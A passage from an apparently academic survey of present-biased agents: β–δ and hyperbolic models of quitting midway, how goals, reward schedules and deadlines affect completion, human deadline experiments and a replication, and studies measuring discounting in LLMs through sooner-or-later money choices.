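In the path formula, a slow start followed by a burst at the end is a sign of bias in agents that finish. These agents fall between those that never start and those that finish without trouble. If a run's log records how much the agent did in each step, the pace gives information about γ even when the run succeeds. But a slow start could have other causes, such as the time an agent needs to learn how the task works.

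### Cheap bursts of work

When α is close to 1, a large burst of work takes little more effort than the same amount done steadily. This raises the threshold, so even mildly biased agents can quit midway. The table compares four values of α. Its third column gives γ, the agent's current pace as a share of the pace it plans for later steps, when β = 0.7.

| α | Cost of a step twice as large | Current pace as a share of the planned pace | β0 for 100 steps | Limit of β0 for long tasks |
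|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 3% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 49% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 times | 70% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32 times | 91% | 0.45 | 0.41 |

An agent with β = 0.7 works at an almost even pace when α = 5, because postponing work would greatly increase the effort needed later. When α = 1.1, it does almost nothing at first, since catching up later seems to take little extra effort. It reasons the same way at every step, so it nears the deadline with most of the work undone. The burst of work it had planned for later is now the current step, and it no longer discounts the effort involved.

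Akagi and colleagues describe such an agent as overconfident about its future performance. They note that when α is small, the agent makes little progress until near the end, so it has usually wasted little work if it quits. When bursts of work take little effort, more agents can quit midway, but those that do waste less work.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find a similar effect in their two-stage projects when an hour of work achieves more on a longer day. Naive people then plan to do as much as possible on one long day, which adds to their tendency to leave the larger part for later. If they could do the whole project in a single day, they would always plan to do so, but they might put it off every day, never starting and so wasting no effort. The progress task doesn't include cases where longer days are more productive per hour, because α is always above 1 and bursts always carry some penalty.

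These thresholds are lower than most estimates of β in people. The household estimate of 0.53 is just below the threshold for a 100-step task with α = 2. The experimental estimates for effort, between 0.82 and 0.89, are above the threshold even with α = 1.1. If the experimental estimates are right, a typical person would not quit a 100-step progress task midway because of present bias alone. But these estimates are averages, and some people have a much lower β. Many real projects also have later stages that are inherently harder, which makes quitting more likely than in a progress task, where every step has the same cost curve.

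### Long-run impatience

Akagi and colleagues set δ = 1, so the agent values a reward after 200 steps as much as one after two. Akagi and Kurashima allow δ to be lower. The same two inequalities give the agent's path, but the agent no longer plans an even pace for the later steps. It plans to do more in each one than in the one before, because more distant costs matter less to it. With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, each later step in the plan is 11% larger than the previous one.

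In the formulas, a weighted sum replaces the number of steps left. With d = δ^(1/(α−1)) and n = T − t as before,

p_t = S_n / (S_n + γd^(n+1)), where S_n = d + d² + … + d^n.

The quitting condition still compares q_t with R/θ^α, and q_t is now

q_t = (p_1 × … × p_t)^α / (S_{n−1} + γd^n)^(α−1),

where S_0 = 0. Setting δ = 1 turns S_n back into n and recovers the earlier formulas.

Akagi and Kurashima prove that each δ again has one threshold, and their calculations show that it tends to rise as δ falls. For four steps and α = 2, the threshold is 0.59 with δ = 1, 0.61 with δ = 0.9 and 0.72 with δ = 0.5. An agent with β = 0.65 can therefore quit midway when δ = 0.5, but not when δ is 0.9 or 1. For α = 2, the threshold is above 1/(1 + δ) for tasks of any length.

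If β = 1, q_t falls with every step for any δ, so exponential discounters never quit midway. If β < 1, a low δ leads the agent to plan heavier steps for the end, and its present bias then makes it balk at each one when it has to do it.

Two studies cited by Akagi and Kurashima suggest that δ matters for what people do. In a field study, Meier and Sprenger found that δ was more strongly related than β to loan defaults and credit scores. In a study of trainee truck drivers, adding δ to β improved predictions of smoking, credit scores and job performance. Akagi and Kurashima acknowledge that neither study tests their model directly.

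How much δ matters also depends on how long a step is. A δ of 0.99 per year is practically 1 per minute, so an agent that discounts by clock time would behave as if δ were 1 on a task of a few hours. Long-run impatience could affect short tasks only if the agent discounted much faster, or if it discounted by the number of steps rather than by elapsed time.

### When quits should happen

The formula also suggests that if R/θ^α varies widely across tasks, most midway quits should come close to the deadline. This is an inference from the results of Akagi and colleagues, who don't make the prediction themselves.

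In the worked example, the agent quits after two steps if R/θ^α is at least 0.38 (q_1) but less than 0.54 (q_2). Whenever q_t is rising, the agent quits after t steps on tasks with R/θ^α between q_{t−1} and q_t. The larger that gap, the more tasks fall into it. The gaps grow towards the end because each lost step is a larger share of the time left, rising from 1/200 when 200 steps remain to 1/2 when two remain. If many four-step tasks had values of R/θ^α spread evenly between 0.31 and 1.72, the range in which this agent starts and then quits, it would quit after one step on 5% of them, after two steps on 11% and after three steps on 84%.

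In a 200-step task with the same α and β, finishing seems 46 times as demanding just before the last step as at the start. With so wide a range, it is more realistic to assume that tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with equally many tasks in each doubling of R/θ^α. About 9% of midway quits would then come in the first half of the task and about 70% after step 180. Nearly a third of all midway quits would come just before the last step.

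Agents with a weaker bias can also quit only late in the task. If β is just below β0, the effort needed to finish seems to fall with each step at first and then rise. Such an agent can quit only once the perceived effort has risen above its starting level.

The prediction depends on how much the tasks vary. If R/θ^α were the same for every task, agents with the same β would all quit at the same step, which could be early or late. A survey of real runs would also mix agents and tasks with different values of β and α. So a cluster of quits in the middle would not rule out present bias unless the researcher knew that the rewards and goals varied widely.

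The shape of the discount function matters even more. *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (Akagi, Kim and Kurashima) replaces separate steps with continuous time and the β–δ rule with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt). With α = 2, the agent's equivalent of q_t rises until (1 + √3)/k before the deadline, or about 2.7/k, and then falls. An agent still working at that point always finishes. If the total time allowed is shorter than (1 + √3)/k, the agent never quits midway.

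With T = 200 and k = 0.1, for example, no agent quits in the last 27 units of time. If tasks are again evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, a little over half of the midway quits come in the first half of the task. This is because a hyperbolic agent discounts the reward less and less as the deadline approaches, until effort and reward have nearly the same weight. Under the β–δ rule, the gap in weight remains even in the last step, because the effort is immediate and the reward still counts as later.

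Agents can also quit midway under discount rules other than β–δ. Akagi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study a broad family of discount functions, including exponential and hyperbolic ones, and work out when an agent finishes, never starts or quits after partial progress. A record of late quits would favour the β–δ version of present bias, whereas quits that occur only well before the deadline would fit the hyperbolic version better. There is little evidence from people to decide between the two. In their paper on the hyperbolic agent, Akagi, Kim and Kurashima call the lack of experimental data a significant limitation.

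The choice between the two models also depends on how often the agent can make decisions. A professor who reviews a student's thesis once a week decides in weekly steps, which suits the β–δ rule. A continuous-time model better suits someone who can stop at any moment. With it, the researcher also doesn't have to choose how long "now" lasts.

An experiment could distinguish either kind of present bias from a simpler explanation, such as a context window that fills up after 100 steps. In both models, the time left until the deadline strongly affects when the agent quits. Suppose a researcher raised the limit from 200 steps to 400 for the same kinds of task, and told the agent about the change. A present-biased agent would finish some tasks it used to abandon, and its remaining quits should tend to come later. An agent that stops because its context window is full should still stop at around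 step 100, if it fills the window at the same rate.

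## Goals, interim rewards and deadlines in theory and with people

A present-biased agent with β = 0.25 starts the four-step task with a goal of 10 and a reward of 50, then quits after two steps. To get the work finished, a manager could lower the goal, raise the reward, pay for parts of the work or change the deadlines. The closed-form model gives the effect of each change. Researchers have tested deadlines on people, and the results are less encouraging than the theory.

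### How high to set the goal

A manager with a fixed reward and a fixed number of steps must decide how high to set the goal. The agent will stop at a goal that is too low, although it would have done more for the same reward, and will quit midway or never start if the goal is too high. Akagi and colleagues calculate the highest goal that the agent will reach.

For an agent with β at or above the threshold β0, finishing never seems more expensive than it did at the start. The best goal therefore makes the task just worth starting:

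θ = R^(1/α) × (T − 1 + γ)^((α−1)/α).

For an agent with β below β0, the last step is the hardest to accept, because so much work has piled up by then. The best goal makes that step just worth taking. With α = 2, it is

θ = √(βR) × (1 + β)(1 + β/2) … (1 + β/(T − 1)).

For a reward of 50 and four steps, the best goal is 14.1 for an unbiased agent and 13.6 for an agent with β = 0.7, but only 5.4 for an agent with β = 0.25. The agent with β = 0.25 starts and then quits if the goal is between 5.4 and 12.7, and never starts if it is higher. The goal of 10 is nearly twice what this agent will complete for a reward of 50. Akagi and Kurashima show that a lower δ reduces the best achievable goal further.

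### One reward or several

The manager can also divide the task into periods, each with its own goal and payment. In the version Akagi and colleagues analyse, the agent learns of each payment only when its period begins, and the manager may set only goals that the agent will reach. The manager chooses the number of periods, the length of each one and how much of the total reward to pay for it.

With α = 2 and δ = 1, the best schedule depends only on β and the length of the task. If β is at least 1/2, a single reward at the end is best. If β is at most √2 − 1 (about 0.414), the manager should pay an equal share after every step. Between these values, the best interval between payments is close to β²/(1 − 2β) steps, rounded up, or the whole task if that is shorter. The formula gives 3 steps for β = 0.45 and 13 steps for β = 0.49.

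Solving the goal formula for R gives the total reward needed to secure 10 units of work in four steps. With β = 0.25 and a single payment, the total is 172. With two periods, each has a goal of 5 and requires a reward of 5² / (0.25 × 1.25²) = 64, for a total of 128. With four periods, each has a goal of 2.5 and requires a reward of 2.5² / 0.25 = 25, for a total of 100.

| β | One reward at the end | A reward every two steps | A reward every step |
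|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 172 | 128 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| 0.70 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 35.7 |

Splitting the reward helps a strongly biased agent because it limits how much work can pile up. With a single reward, the agent with β = 0.25 leaves 6.6 of the 10 units for the last step, and its true effort is 47. With a reward at every step, it does 2.5 units each time, its true effort falls to 25, and the manager pays less.

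An agent with β = 0.7 spreads its work fairly evenly anyway, so it gains little from splitting the task. Splitting also hurts the agent by shortening the time it perceives. The agent treats the current step as only a fraction γ of a full step. In a single long period, the later steps, which it sees at full length, make up for this, but each additional period has its own final step with nothing after it. In the formula, dividing the task into k periods reduces the perceived time from T − (1 − γ) steps to T − k(1 − γ).

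Strongly biased agents gain more from interim rewards when the task is longer. For a 100-step task with a total reward of 100, an agent with β = 0.25 does 17.4 units of work if the whole reward comes at the end and 50 units if it gets a reward of 1 at every step. An unbiased agent would do 100 units for the single final reward.

#### Computing a schedule

For other values of α there is no such simple rule, but a computer can find the best schedule by dynamic programming, which solves short tasks first and uses the answers to solve longer ones. Let F(t) be the contribution of a single period of t steps. When α = 2, F(t) is the square of the progress the agent makes in that period for a reward of 1. The best total for a task of T steps is then

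v(T) = the largest value of F(t) + v(T − t), for t from 1 to T,

with v(0) = 0. In words, the computer tries every length for the first period and adds the best total it has already found for the remaining steps.

For β = 0.25, F is 0.25 for one step, 0.39 for two, 0.49 for three and 0.58 for four. A two-step task gives 0.39 as a single period and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 as two one-step periods, so two periods are better. One-step periods are also best for three steps, with a total of 0.75, and for four, with a total of 1.00. Progress is the square root of the product of the reward and this total, so 10 units of work on the four-step task require a reward of 10²/1.00 = 100, compared with 10²/0.58 = 172 for a single period. For a 200-step task, the method needs about 20,000 such comparisons, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

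Akagi and Kurashima use the same procedure with δ below 1 and find that the best schedule is very sensitive to δ. For a 100-step task with α = 2 and β = 0.7, their formulas imply that the manager should pay once, at the end, if δ = 1, about every 8 steps if δ = 0.99, and about every 3 steps if δ = 0.9. When δ is 0.6 or lower, they find that paying at every step is best whatever the value of β. A distant reward loses value at every step of delay, so even a small difference in patience can change the best schedule considerably. A manager who wanted to use these results would therefore need good estimates of β and δ, measured per step of the task.

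### Shorter deadlines and interim deadlines

Making the deadline earlier never helps in the progress task, though managers often respond to procrastination this way. For the agent with β = 0.25 and a goal of 10, the single reward needed rises as the time gets shorter.

| Steps allowed | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 172 |
| 3 | 202 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 1 | 400 |

This follows from the goal formula, in which each additional step multiplies the achievable goal by another factor of the form 1 + β/m, where m is a whole number, and each factor is greater than 1. For agents above the threshold, the achievable goal grows with T − 1 + γ, so more time helps them too. The same is true for any δ. A shorter deadline leaves less opportunity to put work off, but it also concentrates the work, and in this model the second effect is always larger.

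An interim deadline can have the opposite effect. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two small projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort without a project, 4 with one project and 9 with both. Passing the course is worth 16, and the student has β = 1/2, so the student always values the reward at 8.

In the first week, the student plans to do one project in each of the later weeks, for a perceived effort of 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5. In the second week, doing one project now and the other later seems to take an effort of 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both for the last week seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so the student waits. In the last week, doing both projects takes the full effort of 9. This is more than 8, so the student drops the course.

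If the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, the student finishes. The easiest way to complete the course now seems to take 5 units of effort when judged in the first week, 6 in the second and 4 in the third, always below 8. In the graph of the task, the deadline deletes the node where two weeks have passed and no project is done, which is where the student would otherwise have quit.

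Shortening the whole course to two weeks would not have worked, because the student would face the same choice between 6 and 5.5 in the first week, put off both projects and drop out in the second. A final deadline limits the total time but still lets the student leave all the work to the end, which an interim deadline prevents.

Interim deadlines help in the progress task as well. Akagi and colleagues don't analyse deadlines without separate payments, but we can work out an example from their rule for how the agent chooses. Suppose the agent with β = 0.25 must complete at least 2.5 units by the end of the first step, 5 by the second and 7.5 by the third, or lose the final reward. It does the minimum each time. At the start, it perceives the total effort as 4 × 6.25 for the current step plus 3 × 6.25 for the other three, or about 44. This figure falls after every step, so the original reward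 of 50 is now enough for the agent to finish.

A final reward of 50 units is enough, half the 100 needed with four separate payments. The agent could lose the whole reward at any deadline, so the same 50 units motivate all four steps, while each separate payment motivates only the work in its own period. The comparison depends on assuming that the agent ignores payments it has not yet heard about. Akagi and colleagues leave to future work schedules in which the agent sees several rewards at once.

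Interim deadlines also deter some agents from starting. If the reward is between 31 and 44, the agent starts the task and then quits when there are no interim deadlines, but doesn't start when there are. This is better for the agent, which no longer wastes effort, but the manager loses unfinished work that might have been useful.

#### Smaller pieces without extra pay

Kleinberg and Oren also consider a manager who can divide one large task into pieces but can't add rewards or deadlines. The task takes c units of effort in total, the reward is r, and the manager faces many agents whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the best division into k pieces, the share of agents who finish is (1 − c/r)^(1/k).

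If the task takes 75 units and the reward is 100, a quarter of the agents finish it when it is undivided. Half finish if the manager divides it into pieces of 25 and then 50, and 71% finish with four pieces of about 10, 15, 21 and 29. The early pieces are smaller because an agent at the start also has to weigh all the later work. With this division, every agent who starts also finishes.

Dividing a task this way helps because, at each decision, the agent gives full weight to the effort of only one step. It assumes that the effort can be split into separate steps, with a new decision before each one.

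### Rewards that the agent never collects

So far the manager has set only goals that the agent will reach. A manager who doesn't care whether the agent reaches the goal can promise a reward for one that is too high, let the agent work towards it and pay nothing when it quits. Akagi and colleagues call this an exploitative reward.

In the four-step example with a reward of 50, the best unattainable goal gets 3.3 units of work from the agent with β = 0.25, less than the 5.4 units from the best attainable goal. But in a 100-step task with a reward of 100, the best attainable goal for this agent is 17.4 units. If the manager sets a goal of 49.2 instead, the agent quits after 94 steps with 25.2 units done. The manager gets 45% more work, and the agent receives no reward for about 10 units of effort.

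Exploitative rewards become more effective as β gets smaller and as α and T get larger. Akagi and Kurashima add that δ has to be high, since an agent that heavily discounts distant rewards will not do much work for them. The most vulnerable agent is therefore patient in the long run but strongly biased towards the present, so it values the distant reward enough to work for it but keeps postponing the effort needed to earn it.

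Akagi and Kurashima raise three ethical objections. Repeated failure may undermine people's confidence, broken expectations may destroy their trust in whoever set the goal, and the people with the strongest present bias would lose the most. Losing trust is also a practical problem. The model's agent is naive and never learns from being deceived, so the calculation is most plausible for a manager who meets each agent only once. A manager with a budget to spend can also do better without deception, since 100 separate payments of 1 would get 50 units of work from the same agent.

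Some misleading options benefit the agent. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, a doctoral student with β = 1/3 who values her degree at 24 but perceives that value as 8. Every route to the degree starts with a project that takes 6 units of effort. Her supervisor would like her to continue with projects that take 1 and 6 units. If this is the only route, she perceives the total effort as 6 + 7/3 ≈ 8.33, which is more than 8, so she never starts.

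Another route has three further projects of 2 units each and seems to take exactly 8 units of effort. Alice starts with it in mind. After the first project, the route her supervisor prefers seems to take less effort, at 1 + 6/3 = 3 compared with 3.33, so she switches. The supervisor only has to remove a third route that she would otherwise switch to later. She completes the degree for a true effort of 13 and a reward of 24, but only because she began with a plan she would not follow. Kleinberg and Oren compare a similar case to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist and ends up a contented amateur.

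### A model that gives different advice

The continuous-time model with hyperbolic discounting leads to different recommendations. Akagi, Kim and Kurashima prove that in this model, when α = 2, exploitative rewards never increase the agent's final progress. The best goal is always one the agent reaches, even though a hyperbolic agent can also quit midway.

They also prove that splitting a reward into more equal payments always increases progress, however weak the bias. For a task of 100 units of time, a total reward of 100 and k = 0.1, their formulas give 60 units of work for a single payment, 73 for two payments and 87 for ten. As payments become more frequent, the amount of work approaches 100 units, which is what an unbiased agent would do.

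Close to a reward, a hyperbolic agent loses almost all of its bias, while a β–δ agent keeps it. This difference causes the different quitting times and probably much of the disagreement about splitting. An agent with β = 0.25 still perceives each payment at a quarter of its value, however often the manager pays. Akagi and Kurashima also point to the shapes of the discount functions, but consider the exact reason for the disagreement unresolved.

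In both models, frequent payments suit strongly biased agents. A manager who is unsure which model applies to a mildly biased agent risks relatively little by splitting the reward. In the four-step task, the agent with β = 0.7 needs about a third more reward if it comes in four payments instead of one, and only 9% more if it comes in two. For the agent with β = 0.25, a single payment makes the task 72% more expensive.

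### Tasks with many routes

The formulas require every step of the progress task to have the same cost curve. In a general task graph, where the agent can choose between many routes and each step has its own cost, a computer can easily check whether a particular set of deadlines or rewards works by simulating the agent, but finding the best set is much harder.

Kleinberg and Oren left this as an open question. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) proved that two versions are NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly on all large graphs, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The first problem is to find a set of options to remove so that the agent reaches the goal. The second is to find the smallest total of interim rewards that gets it there. The second problem is NP-hard whether or not the manager may offer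 rewards that the agent never collects, and also if the manager can use penalties.

Approximate answers are hard to find too. Belova and colleagues cite a result by Albers and Kraft about the smallest final reward that would get an agent to the goal if the manager could remove options. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor of √n/3 of the true minimum, where n is the number of nodes in the graph. For 900 nodes, that factor is ten.

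Real tasks may have more structure than the graphs in these proofs. Belova and colleagues found a method for choosing which options to remove, which is practical if every route is short and the manager needs to remove only a few options. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026), they give another method for graphs that branch and rejoin in a simple, tree-like way, provided the total effort takes only a few different values across the possible routes. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even on graphs only slightly more complicated than trees.

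They consider it reasonable to assume that routes are short because no realistic agent would take hundreds of steps in a row. LLM agents do take hundreds of steps on long tasks, so methods that rely on short routes may not apply to them unless someone groups the steps into larger stages.

### Experiments with deadlines

The best-known evidence that deadlines help people comes from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one study, participants had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and a third had only the final deadline.

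Participants with evenly spaced deadlines performed best. Many of those who could choose their own deadlines set ones that would cost them money to miss. These deadlines helped, but less than evenly spaced ones did. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate but only partly correct for it. In the β–δ model, such people are partially naive.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the study in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* and did not reproduce this result. They recruited 124 participants at a US university and randomly assigned them to the same three conditions. Each text had 100 errors, and participants earned 20 cents per error and lost $2 per day late, both twice the original amounts. The sample gave a 90% chance of detecting differences as large as those in the original study.

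The deadlines barely affected any of the three measures of performance. A nearly identical experiment with 120 participants a year earlier had given almost the same result. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, published the replication in 2026.

Hyndman and Bisin's study differed from the original in some ways. The original authors no longer had their instructions, so Hyndman and Bisin reconstructed them, and they ran the task on a computer instead of on paper. They also paid participants a $10 fee so that nobody could lose money overall through late penalties. They point out that, given the reported numbers of errors and late days, many of the original participants should have lost money, but Ariely recalled no such problem.

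Many participants also dropped out of the replication, whereas the original paper implies that everyone finished. The group with evenly spaced deadlines handed in the most work, but still submitted only 52% of the texts.

#### When deadlines reduce completion

A 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, which Hyndman and Bisin describe, is a much closer match for the progress task than proofreading is. Proofreaders could hand in partial work and still get paid, but participants in this experiment received $95 if they studied for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks, and nothing if they didn't. One group could spread the hours as they liked, while the other had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

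Over 60% of the participants without interim deadlines finished, compared with about 40% of those with them. The theory suggests the opposite for strongly biased people, who should benefit from being unable to leave the work until the end. For mildly biased people, interim deadlines slightly raise the reward needed, because they prevent people from doing a little less at the start. But with five weekly steps and α = 2, the increase is at most about 5%. For that to reduce the completion rate by a third, a large share of participants would have to be very close to giving up already.

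Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, also found that deadlines didn't raise completion rates. Students earned money only for tasks they finished by a fixed date, and many chose to set themselves earlier deadlines. Present bias was widespread. Present-biased students put off the work when they had a single task, but managed to control themselves when they had several similar ones.

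That last finding is hard to reconcile with the progress task, in which an agent with a fixed β repeats the same mistake at every step. The students may have learned from the earlier tasks, or the series of tasks may have made it easier to stick to a routine. A model of a naive agent that never learns leaves out both possibilities.

In their later paper, Hyndman and Bisin attribute the poor results in the 2020 experiment to students misjudging how hard the task was. Students with deadlines waited until shortly before the date, found the task harder than expected and ran out of time. The closed-form model can't represent this mistake, since its agent knows the cost of every step in advance and is wrong only about its own future choices.

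Unpredictable changes in the effort a task requires could also explain the result of Burger and colleagues. In *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2020), this effort varies randomly over time, and the best strategy is to wait until it falls below a certain level. For example, a student who has exams this week and a free week afterwards is better off postponing the work. An interim deadline removes that flexibility, so it can hurt even someone with no present bias. Whether it helps overall depends on how much the effort varies and how strong the bias is.

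The null result in the proofreading replication is easier to reconcile with the model. If most participants had a β for effort of 0.8 or 0.9, as experiments tend to find, they would have worked at a fairly even pace even without interim deadlines, so the deadlines would have changed little. But then present bias would not explain why so many of them dropped out.

People's demand for deadlines is also hard to interpret. In the replication, about nine in ten of the participants who could set their own deadlines did so. Their deadlines for the three texts were on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end. A fully sophisticated agent would set such deadlines only if they helped. These participants seem to have known that they might procrastinate, but not which deadlines, if any, would prevent it.

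None of these experiments compared a single final payment with several smaller ones, so they don't test the results on reward schedules. A direct test would repeat the study-hours experiment and compare five weekly payments of $19, each for 15 hours, with a single payment of $95.

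## Do LLMs discount the future? Evidence from sooner-or-later choices

A manager would need to know an LLM agent's β and δ to set its goals and rewards with the formulas above. Economists often measure these in people by asking them to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and researchers have put many such questions to LLMs. The results conflict. Models tested in 2023 and 2024 discounted the future more steeply than people do, while models tested in 2026 discounted it much less steeply. Small changes to the questions often change the answers, and none of these studies gives a β reliable enough to use in the formulas.

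### Early models were less patient than people

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 tended to pick the earlier reward regardless of the amounts. A model that chooses by date alone has no measurable discount rate, because no larger payment would make it wait.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between a smaller amount now and $1,000 later, with delays from one month to 50 years. They first checked whether the answers made basic sense, and six models failed. Four of these, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, sometimes preferred $0 now to money later. The other two didn't consistently value the $1,000 less as the delay grew.

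GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro passed. Ross and colleagues asked each question 100 times, found the immediate amount at which each model switched between the immediate and the later reward, and fitted the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) to the results. All three models discounted more steeply than the people in an earlier experiment. The fit was very close for GPT-4 (R² = 0.99) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.97) but poor for Gemini Pro (0.57).

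In early 2025, another group of researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted its choices closely, but an exponential curve did not. This suggests that GPT-4o, like people, discounts the near future more steeply than the far future. Among the models they tested, the hyperbola fitted larger ones better. But the researchers didn't try the β–δ rule on the same data, and they left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

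### Calculating β and δ from two answers

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, calculated both parameters. They put 14 questions from an international survey to seven LLMs, 100 times each. One question asks for the amount X that would be as attractive in one year as $100 now, and another asks for the equivalent amount Y in ten years. If a period is one year, the β–δ rule gives

100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y,

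and therefore

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

The median answers across the survey's 53 countries and the seven LLMs are $200 and $1,000, which give β = 0.60 and δ = 0.84. For the LLMs alone, the medians are $105 and $259. These give δ = 0.90 and β = 1.05, slightly above the unbiased value of 1.

A β above 1 is the opposite of present bias because it gives the future extra weight. Erdem and Ashok report a β of 1.13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and take it as a sign of poor reasoning. A model would get this value if it asked for nothing extra to wait one year but $310 to wait ten, the lowest and highest amounts in their table. They also report a δ above 1 for four models. This doesn't fit the table, because the models' median answers are at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten, so δ should be at most about 0.97.

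Judging by the amounts, some models may simply have calculated compound interest, although the prompt said no calculation was needed. At 10% interest, $100 grows to $110 in one year and $259 in ten. A model that used the same interest rate for both questions would get β = 1, whatever the rate. If it used 5% for one year and 10% for ten, it would get β = 1.05 without any attitude to the present.

### Newer models look far more patient

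Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that psychologists have given to people with and without heroin addiction. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller amount today and a larger amount later. The answers give a daily hyperbolic discount rate, k, and a reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

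| Who answered | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |
| People in the comparison group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |

Taken at face value, these answers would imply little, if any, present bias. With k = 0.0016, $100 in 90 days is worth $87 today. Under the β–δ rule, a delayed payment is never worth more than β times its amount, so β would have to be at least 0.87.

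But Rios-Sialer and colleagues got very different results when they varied the amounts. For each question, they fixed the immediate payment and the delay, then searched for the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model switched. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions. The average k at the switching points was 0.076, about 30 times the value from the questionnaire, and the median was 0.018, which is above the human value.

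When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it switched its choice on only ten questions. It once chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that the $31 gave "immediate access to the money". That choice implies a k of at least 2.7 per day, about 200 times the human value. When told to answer as a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. Both times it gave almost the same reasoning, which supported only taking the money today. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

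### Why the results conflict

The format of the question probably matters most, since changing it gave such different discount rates for the same model. The order of the options can matter just as much. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set no time limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment every time if it was listed second, but only 23% of the time if it was listed first. Its average of 62% therefore mostly reflects the order of the options rather than moderate patience.

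Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were much more stable. Opus chose the later payment at least 92% of the time in either order, and GPT-5.4 at least 83%. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amounts, choosing to wait in 62.5% of cases for $100,000 and always for $300,000. To reach $100,000 in nine and a half years, $20,000 would have to grow by about 18% a year, so a model that waits for the $100,000 has a discount rate below 18%. However, greater capability does not guarantee consistent answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not consistently trade off delay against reward.

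Reward size may explain part of the conflict between the early and recent results. People discount large amounts less steeply than small ones. If a model used the same discount rate for every amount, it would look less patient than people when the reward is $1,000, as in Ross and colleagues' experiment, and more patient when the rewards are under $100, as in the 27-question test. No study here tests this directly, but reward size had little effect on most of the 30 models.

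Instructions and personas also change the answers, though not always as intended. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then asked them at which of eight questions they would switch from the sooner payment to the later one. The payments were around 20 cents, and the possible discount factors ran from 0.62 to 0.95. The instructions moved only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini across nearly this whole range. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers varied widely.

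DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini were also more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. Moving the imagined person between Iran, Europe and the USA had no consistent effect on any model. In the 27-question test, the heroin persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the twofold difference between the human groups. But when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning under the same persona, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, often because waiting would help the persona's recovery.

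The models have changed a great deal since 2023, and newer ones may really be more patient. These studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the models, because the questions and the human comparison groups changed too. Asking the newer models the old questions would help settle this.

### Questions that separate β from δ

A choice between money now and money after a single delay reveals only the product βδ^t. All 27 questions in the standard questionnaire offer a payment today, so the k estimated from the answers mixes present bias with long-run impatience. The choice between $20,000 in six months and more money in ten years cannot measure present bias, because both payments are in the future. β cancels out, and the answers depend only on δ.

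Erdem and Ashok asked about several delays from today, which separates β from δ only if the β–δ rule is correct. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per year would ask for $200 after one year, or $1,100 after ten, instead of $100 today. Their formulas would give it a β of 0.60, even though its discount function has no sudden drop between now and later.

A more direct method, described earlier, is to move both dates equally far into the future. Suppose a model treats $100 now as equal to $125 in one year, and $100 in one year as equal to $110 in two. In the second pair, both payments are in the future, so δ = 100/110, or 0.91. The first pair gives βδ = 100/125 = 0.80, so β = 0.88. If the premium were the same in both pairs, β would be 1.

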